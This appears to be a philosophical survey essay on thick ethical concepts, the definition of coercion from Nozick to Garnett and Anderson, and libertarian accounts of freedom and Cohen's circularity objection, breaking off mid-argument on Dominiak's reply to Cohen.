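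Blackburn also thought we need to be able to separate description from attitude in order to criticize some of the words we have inherited. In his view, people who call a grown woman cute are responding to a childlike, unthreatening appearance with admiration, desire or envy. To explain what is wrong with this, we have to be able to mention the appearance and deny that it deserves the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a reply available to philosophers who think description and attitude are inseparable. They can accept that "cute" implies something about an unthreatening appearance, as long as that is not all the word describes, and argue that no appearance of that general kind makes it fitting to admire an adult in this way.

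"Frugal" is a convenient example for Blackburn because removing the praise leaves something like "spends little", which anyone can check. It is much harder to say what remains of "cruel" without the condemnation. A hostile use of "frugal" also doesn't show that the word's meaning contains no praise, since the speaker may mean something by the word that it doesn't normally mean.

### Letting evaluation choose the features

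McDowell's first premise assumes that if we can separate description from evaluation, the description alone must determine what the concept applies to. In *From Thick to Thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) rejected this assumption. They accepted that it holds for a slur such as "Kraut", which on their view means "German" with contempt added. They also accepted McDowell's second premise for the concepts that interest moral philosophers. But they thought that the descriptive part of a thick concept might only limit what the concept can apply to, and that evaluation might determine which of those things it does apply to.

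Their analysis of "selfish", in the sense that applies to acts whatever the agent's motives, is roughly that an act is selfish if and only if:

- the act is wrong;
- it has certain features, which the definition does not name, because it somehow brings about the agent's happiness rather than other people's;
- those features make any act that has them wrong.

Suppose a woman chooses 10 units of happiness for herself when she could have given other people 11. A strict impartialist, who thinks everyone's happiness should count equally, will say this was wrong and therefore selfish. Someone who thinks people may give themselves some priority will say it was neither wrong nor selfish. If she could have given others 1,000 units instead, both would probably call her selfish. They disagree about the first case because they differ on which ways of favouring oneself are wrong, but they mean the same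 thing by "selfish". Neither could use the word for an act that merely showed a lack of self-respect, because such an act does not favour oneself over others.

We can understand both "wrong" and "brings about the agent's happiness rather than other people's" without the concept of selfishness, so the analysis does separate evaluation from description. But the description alone covers every act of favouring oneself, including buying one's own lunch, and we need moral judgement to pick out the selfish ones. McDowell's outsider would therefore be unable to pick them out, as McDowell predicted.

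Jonathan Dancy objected to Allan Gibbard's earlier analysis of this kind, arguing that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term. Elstein and Hurka replied that this is true but irrelevant. The descriptive part of "distributively just", for example, has all distributions as its extension, which is not the extension of the full term.

Virtues and vices needed a different treatment, with an evaluation inside the description. Elstein and Hurka suggested that a courageous act is one in which someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm, where this makes the act good. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilization was worth more than their lives. A man who risks death to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy, and distinguishing his act from theirs requires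 knowing what is worth dying for.

Cruelty works in a similar way. Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can reduce it to a description such as "causes deep suffering". Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to prevent him from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answered that cruelty involves causing some *evil*, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons did not want the pain and were not indifferent to it, and wasting a great talent is an evil or the loss of a great good.

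Some philosophers might object that we can't identify the goods that matter for courage without first making judgements about courage. Elstein and Hurka thought this implausible. If each virtue had its own kind of goodness, someone could know that a goal was worth dying for but not whether it was worth sticking to despite distractions. This seems a good reply, although they did not claim to have proved that all thick concepts reduce to thin ones. They called their analyses sketches and were answering only the argument from disentangling.

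The analysis of selfishness has to be moralized, because if we delete its judgements of wrongness, nothing remains to pick out the selfish acts. But if we delete the judgement that cruel acts are bad, we can still define cruelty as causing some evil to someone out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. This definition isn't value-free, since to apply it we have to judge what is bad for people. It is non-moralized, however, because we don't have to judge whether anybody has acted wrongly or violated a right, and it leaves open whether cruelty is ever justified.

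This definition doesn't quite fit. A surgeon working before anaesthetics might have performed so many amputations that he no longer cared how much they hurt. He caused great pain and was indifferent to it, but many people would hesitate to call him cruel if he worked quickly and saved his patients. We could repair the definition by counting only the kinds of indifference that make an act bad. Elstein and Hurka would probably not object, since they thought that many concepts need both an evaluation inside the description and some features left unspecified. But with that repair, we would have to judge what the surgeon did before we could decide whether he was cruel.

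Stephan Burton had earlier proposed that a thick term means "good" or "bad" because of some *particular instance* of a descriptive feature. On this view, a selfish act is bad in a certain way because of the particular way it puts the agent first. Taking a benefit for oneself might not be selfish if two other people go without, but might be if seven do. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that it is unclear how we would recognize which details matter without relying on our understanding of selfishness.

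### Meaning or use

Everyone in this debate agrees that calling someone generous is normally praise. They disagree about whether the praise is part of the meaning of "generous" or only part of how people use the word. Väyrynen's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (last revised in January 2025) treats this as a question for linguistics as well as ethics, and compares the answers by testing them on example sentences.

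Some sentences suggest that evaluation is part of the meaning of "cruel". For example, "Mocking him was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds wrong. A simple explanation is that cruel acts are bad by definition, so the speaker has contradicted himself.

The word "chaste" is evidence for the opposite view. People who reject the sexual morality behind it are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste. But they are also reluctant to say that she *isn't* chaste, to ask whether she is, or to say that if Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan, though none of these last three implies that she is chaste. If the praise were part of what "Isolde is chaste" asserts, it should disappear when the speaker denies the sentence or turns it into a question. Instead it seems to survive, much as a speaker who says "I don't regret joining the party" or asks "Do I regret joining the party?" takes for granted that they joined.

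Brent Kyle, who thinks that the evaluation is part of the meaning, explains this reluctance differently. On his account, people avoid saying that Isolde isn't chaste because it tends to suggest that she is *un*chaste, which is also a moral judgement. They avoid the question and the conditional because both treat her being chaste as a real possibility, and Kyle thinks that people who see nothing good about sexual restraint should conclude that nobody is chaste. He may be right, but he needs two explanations, while his opponents need only one.

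Another test is whether speakers can cancel the evaluation. They can't easily do so directly. It sounds odd to say that someone was selfish to take the last piece of cake and then add that you don't mean to suggest anything bad. Experiments with ordinary speakers have mostly tested this direct kind of cancellation. Indirect cancellation seems to work better. Some people accept that someone could truthfully and neutrally describe Isolde as chaste, whether or not chastity is good. And a man who enjoyed a carnival might complain that it wasn't lewd and hope that next year's will be. He doesn't seem to be hoping for a bad carnival, as he would be if "lewd" meant bad in a certain way.

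These results make it hard to treat the evaluation as an ordinary hint. Someone invited to a party who answers "I have to work" suggests that she won't come, but she can add "though I don't mean that I won't be there" without sounding odd. The evaluation isn't quite like the contrast in "Shaq is tall but agile" either, which comes from the conventional meaning of "but" and which we can remove by saying "and" instead. Few thick terms have such a neutral counterpart. Other philosophers think that the evaluation is a presupposition, which comes from the word's conventional meaning or the speaker's assumptions.

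Väyrynen thinks the evaluation is usually in the background, because most people who use a word like "lewd" accept the evaluation, and everyone knows they do. It becomes the topic only when somebody objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* contrasts such words with slurs. It sounds much worse to say that Hans can be neutrally described as a "kraut", whether or not that's a bad thing, than to make the same claim about describing Isolde as "chaste".

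The evidence that evaluation belongs to use rather than to meaning is strongest for words that many people already dislike, such as "chaste" and "lewd". Väyrynen thinks that people could in principle object to almost any thick term. But "Whether or not it was bad, one can neutrally describe the torture as cruel" sounds strange, and it isn't obvious that this is only because we all agree about torture. Whether evaluation belongs to use might also vary from word to word.

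If the evaluation is part of a word's meaning, a morally neutral definition leaves out some of that meaning. The definition might still cover the right acts, and we might have good reasons to adopt it, but it would be a revision and we ought to say so. A definition that includes the evaluation faces the difficulty Grill raised for Shiffrin's account of paternalism. People who see nothing wrong with paternalism would have to say that it never occurs, just as people who see nothing good in chastity would have to say that nobody is chaste.

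If the evaluation belongs only to how people use the word "paternalism", and not to its meaning, someone can say that there is plenty of paternalism and that none of it is wrong. A neutral definition could then give the word's whole meaning. Anyone who argued that an act was wrong because it was coercive would need a further premise, that coercion is at least pro tanto wrong. Most listeners would supply this premise without noticing, but somebody could challenge it.

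This would not guarantee that anyone can write the neutral definition, because the word might be as hard to define as "painful". The definition also would not have to be value-free. Even if the judgement that an act is bad comes only from how people use "cruel" and not from what the word means, the meaning may still include a judgement about what is bad for the victim.

A neutral definition also doesn't stop people from hearing a word as criticism. Suppose a political philosopher defines coercion neutrally in her first chapter and writes in her ninth that taxation is coercive. If evaluation belongs to a word's use rather than its meaning, her definition may be perfect and her claim about taxes true. Most readers will still think she is complaining about taxes, so if she isn't, she needs to remind them that she is using the word neutrally.

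## Coercion

Anyone who calls taxation coercive needs to explain what a tax office has in common with a mugger but not with a shop, since all three attach consequences to not paying. Most philosophers who have tried to explain this have started from Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969).

### Nozick's conditions and the baseline

In the slightly simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, Nozick held that a man coerces a woman out of doing something if and only if:

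1. he aims to keep her from doing it;
2. he communicates a claim to her;
3. his claim indicates that if she does it, he will bring about something that makes doing it less desirable to her than not doing it;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she does not do it;
6. part of her reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

A mugger meets these conditions because he keeps a passer-by from leaving with her wallet. A policeman who drags a protester to a van doesn't, because he moves the protester by force instead of influencing his choices. A blackmailer whose victim tells him to publish doesn't meet them either, since on Nozick's view coercion has to succeed. Philosophers have disputed the last two results.

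A more serious problem is that ordinary sales also seem to meet the conditions for coercion. A travel agent wants a customer not to keep her money, and tells her that if she keeps it, she will get no holiday. She believes him and pays. Any offer can be worded as a threat in this way. Both a robber and the maker of an expensive life-saving drug could say "your money or your life."

To separate threats from offers, we can compare the proposed outcome that the recipient would like less with a baseline of what would normally happen. For the passer-by, that outcome is keeping her wallet and getting hurt. Normally she would keep it and not get hurt, so the mugger is threatening her. For the customer, it is getting no holiday, but people who haven't paid for holidays don't normally get them, so the travel agent is only making an offer.

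Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This could mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. A teacher who expects silence from a class, for example, may think the students should be quiet without predicting that they will be. The difference usually doesn't matter, as with mugging, which is both unusual and wrong, but Nozick saw that it sometimes does.

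In Robert Nozick's example, an owner regularly beats his slave. One day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task, and the slave does it. The slave had every reason to expect a beating, so the proposal is an offer when compared with what would probably have happened. But morality requires that nobody beat him at all, and compared with that, the owner has threatened him. Nearly everyone will think the owner coerced the slave, so a baseline based only on what the owner would otherwise have done gives the wrong answer.

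Nozick proposed that when the moral and predicted baselines diverge, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline. In another of Nozick's examples, a dealer tells a regular customer that he will stop supplying drugs unless the customer beats somebody up. Morality presumably requires the dealer not to supply drugs, but the customer prefers the predicted course of events, in which the drugs keep coming, so this is also a threat.

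Both verdicts seem right, but the rule is hard to defend, because it always picks whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Suppose an uncle has paid his nephew's rent for years as a present, and now says he will stop unless the nephew visits his grandmother. On Nozick's rule, the uncle is threatening the nephew. Some people will accept this, but others will think that an uncle may attach conditions to a present. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed that they should always be decisive. But most people would prefer free electricity, and a company that cuts off customers for not paying their bills isn't normally coercing them.

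Nozick denied that employers coerce workers who have to choose between a badly paid job and starvation, because the employers are acting within their rights. David Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, objected that this treats coercion as an essentially moral concept. He proposed instead predicting what the worker's situation would be if the employer were not actively holding him back. A destitute man on an island, for example, might have only one possible employer, who offers him a pittance and also stops anyone from building a boat. The pittance is better than nothing, but worse than what the man could get on the mainland, so Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive. The same test gives the right answer about the slave, who could do much better if his owner didn't keep him there, and it doesn't require a moral judgment about slavery.

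The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the ban on boats coerces the islander, not the job offer. It is also hard to say what counts as holding someone back. A landowner's fence stops a hungry worker from growing his own food. If fences count, a great many employers coerce their workers. If they don't, we need a reason, and the obvious one is that the landowner has a right to the fence.

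The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had taken the first option in 1923. He argued that property law stops people without property from taking food, and that this lets employers pressure them. Workers can pressure employers in turn by withholding their labour. Hale thought that nearly all incomes came from coercion of this kind, and that saying so did not condemn it. His position is consistent, but it makes coercion so common that we would need another word for threats like a mugger's.

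### Proposing to violate a right

Other philosophers have taken the second option and defined coercion in terms of rights. The most influential was Alan Wertheimer, who argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal is coercive if it meets two conditions. First, the person making it proposes to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating one of her rights. Second, the proposal leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes trivial threats, and whether it is met depends on the demand as well as the threat. Someone facing a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, even if she could reasonably refuse to commit a murder.

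In *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, Berman (2002) asks when a conditional proposal of the form "Unless you x, I will y" is coercive. Berman's answer, roughly, is that making such a threat is wrong if carrying it out would be wrong. This test needs no baseline but still requires a moral judgement.

Such accounts are attractive because of what people want to know when they ask about coercion. As Garnett points out in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018), they often want to establish that the person making the threat acted wrongly, that the victim is not fully to blame for what she did, or that nobody should hold her to what she agreed to. For example, Kiener notes in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that coerced consent to a medical procedure is invalid. It would be surprising if such serious conclusions followed merely from someone being under pressure.

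Garnett adapts a pair of cases from Wertheimer in which a customer urgently needs medicine. In the first, a private pharmacist offers to prepare it for $50, a reasonable price that the customer can easily afford. In the second, a pharmacist whose salary comes from public funds has a duty to provide the medicine for free but demands a $50 kickback. Both customers pay the same amount for the same reason, but only the second seems to have a good claim to get the money back. The difference seems to be that the second customer already had a right to the medicine.

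But a predictive baseline can separate the two cases too, as long as public pharmacists usually obey the rules, because only the second customer expected free medicine. It fails to separate them only if we suppose that every public pharmacist in town has been taking kickbacks for years. The second customer then expects to pay, as the slave expects a beating, and a demand for $50 is no worse than usual. Most people will still think she should get her money back. Garnett accepts that a moral difference always comes with some non-moral difference, but thinks that the non-moral difference matters here only because of the moral one.

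Garnett then describes three cases that are harder for the rights-based account:

- A woman tells her boyfriend, who loves her desperately and cannot imagine a worthwhile life without her, that she will leave him unless he cuts his ties with his religious community. He pleads with her and then does it.
- A man in extreme poverty accepts $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price, from a buyer who bears no direct responsibility for his poverty.
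- A man who often drinks and drives stops doing so, against his own opinion of the law, because the government introduces a fair penalty.

The boyfriend has no right to have the relationship continue, the poor man has no right to the buyer's money, and the driver has no right to escape a fair penalty. On the rights-based account, therefore, none of them was coerced, though many people think at least one of them was.

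Wertheimer and Berman can reply that people may use the word "coercion" here, but that nothing important follows. Wertheimer wrote that hard choices that do not arise from injustice are "not coercive in any important moral sense". Berman held that claims of coercion serve only to support the three conclusions about wrongdoing, blame and agreements. This reply is convincing about the driver if we want to know whether the government wronged him, but less so about the boyfriend, whose friends might accept that his girlfriend was free to leave and still think that something had gone badly wrong.

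Blackmail raises a different problem, because the threat seems wrong even though carrying it out would not be. Someone who finds out about a politician's affair may have every right to tell a newspaper, but most people think it is wrong to demand £10,000 for keeping quiet. Nuclear deterrence may be the reverse, since some people think a government may threaten a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. White's explanation of blackmail, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is that the blackmailer makes the victim responsible for whether the story comes out, and the victim often should not have to bear that responsibility. That seems a good description of the girlfriend's ultimatum as well. But we still have to decide which responsibilities people should have to bear, so White's explanation still depends on a moral judgement, although it puts that judgement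 in a better place.

### When the rights depend on coercion

Defining coercion by rights, like defining it by wrongful threats, is not in itself circular. The customer who wants her $50 back can argue, without assuming her conclusion, that the public pharmacist owed her the medicine and withheld it until she paid, so he coerced her and should therefore return the money.

A definition of coercion in terms of rights is circular if those rights are then explained in terms of coercion. A landlord might say that a tax on rents is coercive because he has a right to keep the rent. If he then says that he has this right because taking the rent would be coercive, he has given no reason for either claim.

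Contracts are more complicated, because they create rights only if people enter into them freely. If a fishing crew far out at sea refuses to haul in the nets unless the owner doubles their wages, whether this is coercive depends on whether the owner has a right to their work at the old wage. He probably does if they agreed to that wage freely, but not if he got them to sign by threatening to have them beaten, in which case the crew may be coercing nobody. So we can't judge the crew's threat until we have judged the owner's. This is tolerable because the chain of judgments ends with a right that doesn't depend on any agreement, the right not to be beaten. But if every right came from an uncoerced agreement, the chain would never end, and the definition would not settle any case.

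Zimmerman's later objection applies even to definitions that are not circular. In *Taking liberties*, Zimmerman (2002) argues that defining coercion in moral terms makes it a derivative feature of a society, when it was supposed to be one of the basic facts that make the society's institutions right or wrong. A political theory could not begin with the principle that nobody may coerce anybody, because it would first need a list of everyone's rights, and the principle would add very little to that list.

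Under a rights-based definition of coercion, someone in 1850 who sincerely believed that owners had a right to their slaves' labour, and a right to beat them for refusing it, would have to deny that the beatings were coercive. He would be wrong, but an abolitionist who accepted the same definition could not use the coercion as evidence against him, because they would first have to settle the question of rights. The abolitionist would do better with a definition that let him establish coercion by pointing to the beatings.

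The circularity objection to the rights-based definition matters for theories that try to justify or condemn property and the state by their coerciveness, because those theories need coercion to be a basic notion. A court deciding whether to enforce a contract can still use the definition, since it already has a large body of law about who owes what to whom.

### The gunman and the policeman

Scott Anderson thinks philosophers since Nozick have paid too much attention to the victim. A child with an obvious water pistol and a man with a real gun may both intend and believe everything Nozick requires of a coercer, but only the man can coerce anybody. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains this difference by looking at the man's power.

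Anderson asks why threats work. Once a victim has refused to hand over her wallet, shooting her usually gains the robber nothing and exposes him to a murder charge. She can work this out, so she ought to refuse, and he ought to realize that threatening her is pointless. Anderson's explanation is that coercers tend to be much more powerful than their victims. If a man can kill someone with little risk to himself, she would be unwise to test whether he is perfectly rational. Bluffers make their threats believable by imitating people who really have this power. If too many people bluffed, victims would stop giving in, so Anderson compares the credibility of threats to a shared pasture that too many users can exhaust.

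Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, defines coercion as creating or exploiting a difference in power to put substantial limits on what someone else can do. Coercers may use threats, but they may also handcuff people or lock them up, which Nozick's conditions exclude. On this definition, a criminal law can be coercive even for people who are never tempted to break it.

The argument for leaving moral judgements out of the definition starts with a gunman robbing a woman in an alley. A policeman arrives, points his own gun at the man and tells him to leave her alone. The two threats are very similar, but most people think that only the gunman acts wrongly. There are three things we might say about the policeman:

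1. His threat is coercive because it is wrong in some respect.
2. His threat is not coercive, because it is not wrong.
3. His threat is coercive, whether or not it is wrong.

Anderson rejects the first option because threats made to defend other people are not usually even pro tanto wrong. The second contradicts the old idea that states coerce people and need a monopoly on the right to do so. It also makes it hard to explain why the state may stop a private group from enforcing good causes at gunpoint. The group's aims may be as good as the government's, so the objection seems to be to its methods, and we need a name for those methods that also applies to the police. These objections to the first two options leave the third.

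The reply to the first option is too quick. The policeman has an excellent reason to point a gun at someone, but this may still be the kind of act that needs a reason, as blowing up a house does even during a fire. Accepting this would not help those who want a moralized definition, however. If threatening people with guns always needs a justification, presumably that is because of what the act is, and we could define coercion by describing the act. Its wrongness would then be a consequence of the coercion rather than part of it.

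The reply to the second option is better. A defender of Wertheimer could still say that the private group acts wrongly because it has no authority, and that "using threats of violence" is a good name for its methods. The defender would then be conceding that Anderson has identified something important and disputing only what to call it.

Anderson's definition does worse with the pharmacists. Both have the medicine the customer needs, so they seem to have the same power over her, and that power doesn't explain why only one of them should return the $50. Anderson accepts that contract law may need a definition that relies on norms. The boyfriend is also a difficult case. His girlfriend has a great deal of power over him, but it consists entirely in his love for her, which is quite different from the power a gun gives. Anderson's requirement that the victim not be "at fault" for an existing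 difference in power may also reintroduce a moral judgement, unless it means only that the victim didn't cause the difference.

### Two concepts of coercion

Garnett thinks both sides are right, because there are two concepts of coercion. One refers to a kind of wrong, and Garnett accepts the rights-based account of this concept. The other refers to something bad in a person's life, whether or not anyone has done wrong.

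Stephen Darwall has argued that autonomy divides in the same way. It is good for a child to make some of her own decisions about food. Forcing her to eat broccoli deprives her of that good, though her parents may be justified in doing it. Forcing a competent adult to eat broccoli deprives her of the same good and also violates her right to decide for herself.

Garnett finds the second concept of coercion in Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx, both of whom were largely dismissive of moral rights. Bentham thought all law was coercive because being unable to do what one wants is painful. When Marx called wage labour coerced, he was describing how workers lose control of their own activity, not asking whether their contracts were valid.

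This bad thing can't just be a loss of options. Garnett imagines a prisoner who has spent most of her life in jail and is terrified of leaving. During a riot, another prisoner threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, so she does. She has been coerced, though she now has far more options than before. She did lose the option of staying safely in jail, but someone can be coerced without losing any option. Suppose a highwayman would have dropped dead of a heart attack if his victim had refused to pay. She could have kept both her money and her life, but she didn't know that and paid, so he still coerced her.

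Garnett concludes that what is bad about coercion is being subject to another person's will. Physical force and manipulation are two ways of bringing this about. A third is to arrange someone's options, and a woman is subject to another person's will in this way if:

1. she acts because she believes that this is her only way to avoid something bad enough to pass a certain threshold;
2. the other person has acted to get her to do it, by helping to make that belief true or, if it is false, by helping to make her believe it;
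3. the other person's motives for getting her to do it are not all motives that also move her.

The threshold excludes trivial threats, such as a threat to pour her tea down the sink. The third condition excludes most help. If a friend gives her a painkiller so that she will take it and stop hurting, they want the same thing. But if the friend also wants to test a new drug on her, and she doesn't share that aim, she is subject to the friend's will with regard to the test.

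The definition is non-moralized because applying these conditions requires us to know what she believes would be bad for her, but not whether she is right or what anyone has a right to do. Under this definition, a threat to reduce someone to an average income can coerce a very rich man who cannot conceive of living on one, but not a monk who welcomes poverty.

Garnett's verdicts on the main cases are as follows.

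| Case | Coercion as a wrong? | Coercion as something bad in a life? |
|---|---|---|
| Highwayman | yes | yes |
| Girlfriend's ultimatum | no | yes |
| Kidney sale | no | yes |
| Fair penalty for drunk driving | no | yes |
| Customs official | yes | no |

A customs official threatens to seize one of a wealthy traveller's many neckties unless he pays a $100 bribe. The tie would cost $110 to replace, so he pays. He could easily have refused on principle, so he was never subject to the official's will, but he has a moral claim to get his money back. Wertheimer's second question makes this verdict uncertain, because a man with many neckties may have a reasonable alternative to paying. Garnett predicts that people will disagree about cases in which only one of the two concepts applies.

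Garnett doesn't return to the private pharmacist, but the three conditions seem to apply to him. His customer pays because she has no other way to get medicine she urgently needs. He helped make this true by offering to sell it to her, just as the buyer of the kidney did by offering $1,000. And he wants her money, while she wants to get better. So he has coerced her in the second sense, although he charged a fair price and she could easily afford it. Garnett could accept this and say that depending on a single seller for vital medicine is slightly bad for people, but wouldn't be if there were another pharmacy across the road. But it is surprising to call this coercion. The threshold creates the opposite problem for Bentham's claim that all law is coercive, since a small parking fine probably wouldn't reach it.

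Garnett's proposal resolves part of the dispute. A lawyer and a socialist don't contradict each other if the lawyer says that the man who sold his kidney was not coerced, meaning that the sale was valid, and the socialist says that he was, meaning that he had to serve someone else's purposes to survive. The same is true of a worker who takes a dangerous job at very low pay because he would otherwise starve. Garnett thinks the employer has probably not wronged him but has coerced him in the second sense, unless the worker has another acceptable offer. Capitalists and socialists can still disagree about whether this counts against capitalism, which depends on whether politics should be concerned with how well people's lives go or only with their rights, and on whether any other system would do better.

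The proposal also answers Zimmerman. Garnett allows that subjection to another's will may violate a right simply because it is so severe. In that case the second concept helps to explain a right, and the right then helps to determine what counts as coercion in the first sense. This would be circular if there were only one concept of coercion, but we can apply the second concept without knowing anything about rights. The abolitionist could begin with what the whip does to the slave, argue that nobody may do this to anyone, and conclude that the owner's proposal was a wrongful threat.

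Garnett's two concepts may not be enough, however, to explain why the state should stop a private group from enforcing its views at gunpoint. The reason can't simply be that being subject to another's will is bad for people, because the girlfriend's ultimatum is bad in that way too and hardly anyone wants the police to intervene. Nor can it be that the group violates people's rights, if we are still trying to work out what rights people have against it. Anderson's concept seems more useful here than either of Garnett's. Lovett (2024) argues in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* that a mugger subjects the victim to a relationship of subordination, which is part of both what is bad about the victim's situation and what is wrong with the mugging. If so, the two concepts are more closely connected than Garnett's examples suggest, and may not both be needed.

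### Doing without the word

A more drastic solution is to stop using the word "coercion". Wright (2022) recommends this to judges in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, after finding that the word has no settled meaning in cases about confessions, searches, school prayer and many other subjects. In Nevada, a threat to break someone's phone can amount to criminal coercion, but someone who murdered several people because of that threat could not expect a court to accept that he had been coerced.

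Wright makes the same criticism of rulings on the conditions Congress attaches to federal grants, including the 2012 decision about Medicaid. In 1937, the Supreme Court decided that Alabama had joined a federal unemployment scheme "of her unfettered will". Wright thinks it is hopeless to look for the point at which pressure on a state's will becomes compulsion, and wants courts to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of federalism instead.

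Wright's general argument is a dilemma. If coercion means making the alternatives bad enough, any line judges draw will be arbitrary. If it means violating rights or acting unfairly, judges have to work out what rights and fairness require, and once they have done so, they can decide the case without mentioning coercion. Zimmerman makes the second objection too, but concludes that we should not moralize the concept, whereas Wright concludes that we should discard it.

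As Wright says, a rights-based definition can't help a judge discover who has which rights. But people can still use the word "coercion" to say what kind of wrong occurred. A customer who paid because a pharmacist lied to her and one who paid because he withheld her medicine may both deserve their money back, but they have to prove different things. And the benefits and drawbacks of federalism are at least as vague as coercion, so judges who took Wright's advice would probably disagree just as much. They might be clearer about what they disagreed on, which is a real advantage.

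Changing the vocabulary would not resolve the hard cases. When one business demands better terms from another that is close to bankruptcy, lawyers normally ask whether there was economic duress. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, observe that distinguishing economic duress from legitimate hard bargaining has long been difficult in contract law. A judge who avoided the word "coercion" would still have to decide whether the weaker business is bound by what it signed.

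## Freedom

A business that signed a contract to avoid bankruptcy may say that it did not sign voluntarily. Robert Nozick gave a rule for such cases in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If nature limits people's options, their choice is still voluntary, but if other people limit the options, whether the choice is voluntary "depends upon whether these others had the right to act as they did".

The rule fits Nozick's view that employers who stay within their rights do not coerce the workers who have to accept their terms. It also explains why only the public pharmacist's customer should get her $50 back, because the private pharmacist had a right to charge.

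Some libertarians, who think the state should do little more than protect people and their property, define freedom in terms of rights. According to Murray Rothbard, people are free if nobody invades their ownership rights in their own bodies and their legitimate property. This moralized definition implies that stopping people from doing what they have no right to do takes away none of their freedom.

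### Cohen's circle

The circle that G. A. Cohen found in libertarian arguments appears if libertarians also explain rights in terms of freedom:

1. There is justice if nobody violates anyone's rights.
2. Nobody violates anyone's rights if nobody coerces anyone, or in other words restricts anyone's freedom.
3. One person restricts another's freedom only by stopping her from doing something she has a right to do.
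4. So to find out whether there is justice, we have to find out whether anyone has restricted anyone's freedom, and to find that out, we must already know what rights people have.

Cohen called defining freedom in terms of rights and rights in terms of freedom "a tight definitional circle". Libertarians can avoid it by listing people's rights without referring to freedom, but they still argue in a circle if they then defend those rights as protecting freedom.

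In *Against Moralized Freedom*, Matt Zwolinski, himself a libertarian, observes that private houses appeal to people because nobody wants to ask a central planner for permission to paint a bedroom wall. But libertarians who define freedom by rights cannot use this as an argument for private houses. On their definition, the planner's refusal takes away someone's freedom only if he isn't entitled to choose the colour, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

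Libertarians can avoid this circularity in two ways. They can define freedom without mentioning rights, or they can defend property on grounds other than freedom. Zwolinski accepts that the second position is consistent but, following the writer Brian Doherty, suggests calling it "propertarian", because all its moral claims rest on property.

Gifts and sales can create a smaller circle. Suppose a man hands his watch to a stranger. Whether the stranger has a right to the watch depends on whether the man gave it voluntarily. If "voluntarily" means only that nobody violated the man's rights, we need to know whether the stranger violated them by taking the watch, and that depends on whether the man gave it voluntarily. Wysocki concludes in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism* that libertarians also need a non-moralized notion of voluntariness to explain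 how rights pass from one person to another.

Libertarians can often break this smaller circle. If the stranger threatened to break the man's arm, he violated a right unrelated to the watch. But suppose the man was sleepwalking, and the stranger thought the man was being generous. Nobody threatened or deceived the man, yet he didn't really make a gift, and to explain why not, we have to mention his state of mind. Libertarians are still debating these problems. *Reinterpreting Libertarianism* (Dominiak, Wysocki and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on voluntariness and another, by Norbert Slenzok, subtitled "Avoiding circularity".

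### A prisoner and two farmers

Even if libertarians avoid the circle, their definition seems to apply "free" to the wrong cases. Suppose a court justly convicts a robber, and armed guards lock him in a cell. The guards have not violated his rights, so according to Rothbard's definition they have not restricted his freedom. Similarly, Wysocki (2018) notes in *Freedom and Property Rights* that Nozick's rule implies that a wrongdoer pays compensation voluntarily when a court rightfully makes him pay it.

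The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* reports another of Zwolinski's objections to Rothbard, that an observer sometimes could not tell whether someone had been wrongly deprived of freedom without knowing how the situation came about. This isn't a strong objection by itself, since we can't tell whether a bicycle is stolen by looking at it either. But if two men were in identical cells, one guilty and the other framed, most people would say that neither was free, and that they didn't need the trial records to know it.

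In Cohen's best-known example, a farmer called Fred owns land that a villager, Victor, has a right to cross. Another farmer, Giles, owns similar land, which William regularly crosses only because Giles tolerates it. Each farmer then puts up a fence that nobody can get over. Fred is wrong to do so, but Giles is justified. Nozick would have to say that only Victor is forced to use another route, but Cohen thought it obvious that William is too.

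Alan Wertheimer extended the story by supposing that each farmer offers to sell the villager a key to a gate in the fence, and both villagers buy one. Later they ask for their money back, saying they paid under duress. Victor should get his money back, but William shouldn't, and Wertheimer expected even Cohen to agree. If Cohen wants to say both farmers forced the villagers to pay, he needs a further principle to explain why only one payment is binding.

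Cohen could easily supply a principle for giving Victor a refund, which is that Fred charged him for something he already had a right to do. But this principle is about rights, so Wertheimer seems correct that we can't decide who gets a refund just by asking who was forced. This doesn't undermine Cohen's point about the fences, which was that property forces people to do things even when the owners are within their rights. William's longer walk is a good example. Wertheimer accepted that both villagers are forced in a descriptive sense, and thought that Nozick and Cohen both went wrong by assuming that only one answer could be right.

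### Can a rightful fence force anyone?

Dominiak (2018), in *Libertarianism, Freedom and the Problem of Circularity*, makes a bolder claim than Wertheimer. He argues that Cohen contradicts himself by saying that Giles forces William to take another route. The argument uses a distinction from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who separated several things that lawyers call rights. People have a *claim* against someone who owes them a duty. They have a *liberty* to do something if they have no duty not to do it. Giles has a claim that William keep off his land, because William has a duty to keep off it without permission. He also has a liberty to build a fence, because he has no duty to William not to build one. The argument then runs:

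1. Giles has a liberty to build the fence.
2. By building it, he makes William take another route.
3. Suppose that he thereby forces William to take it.
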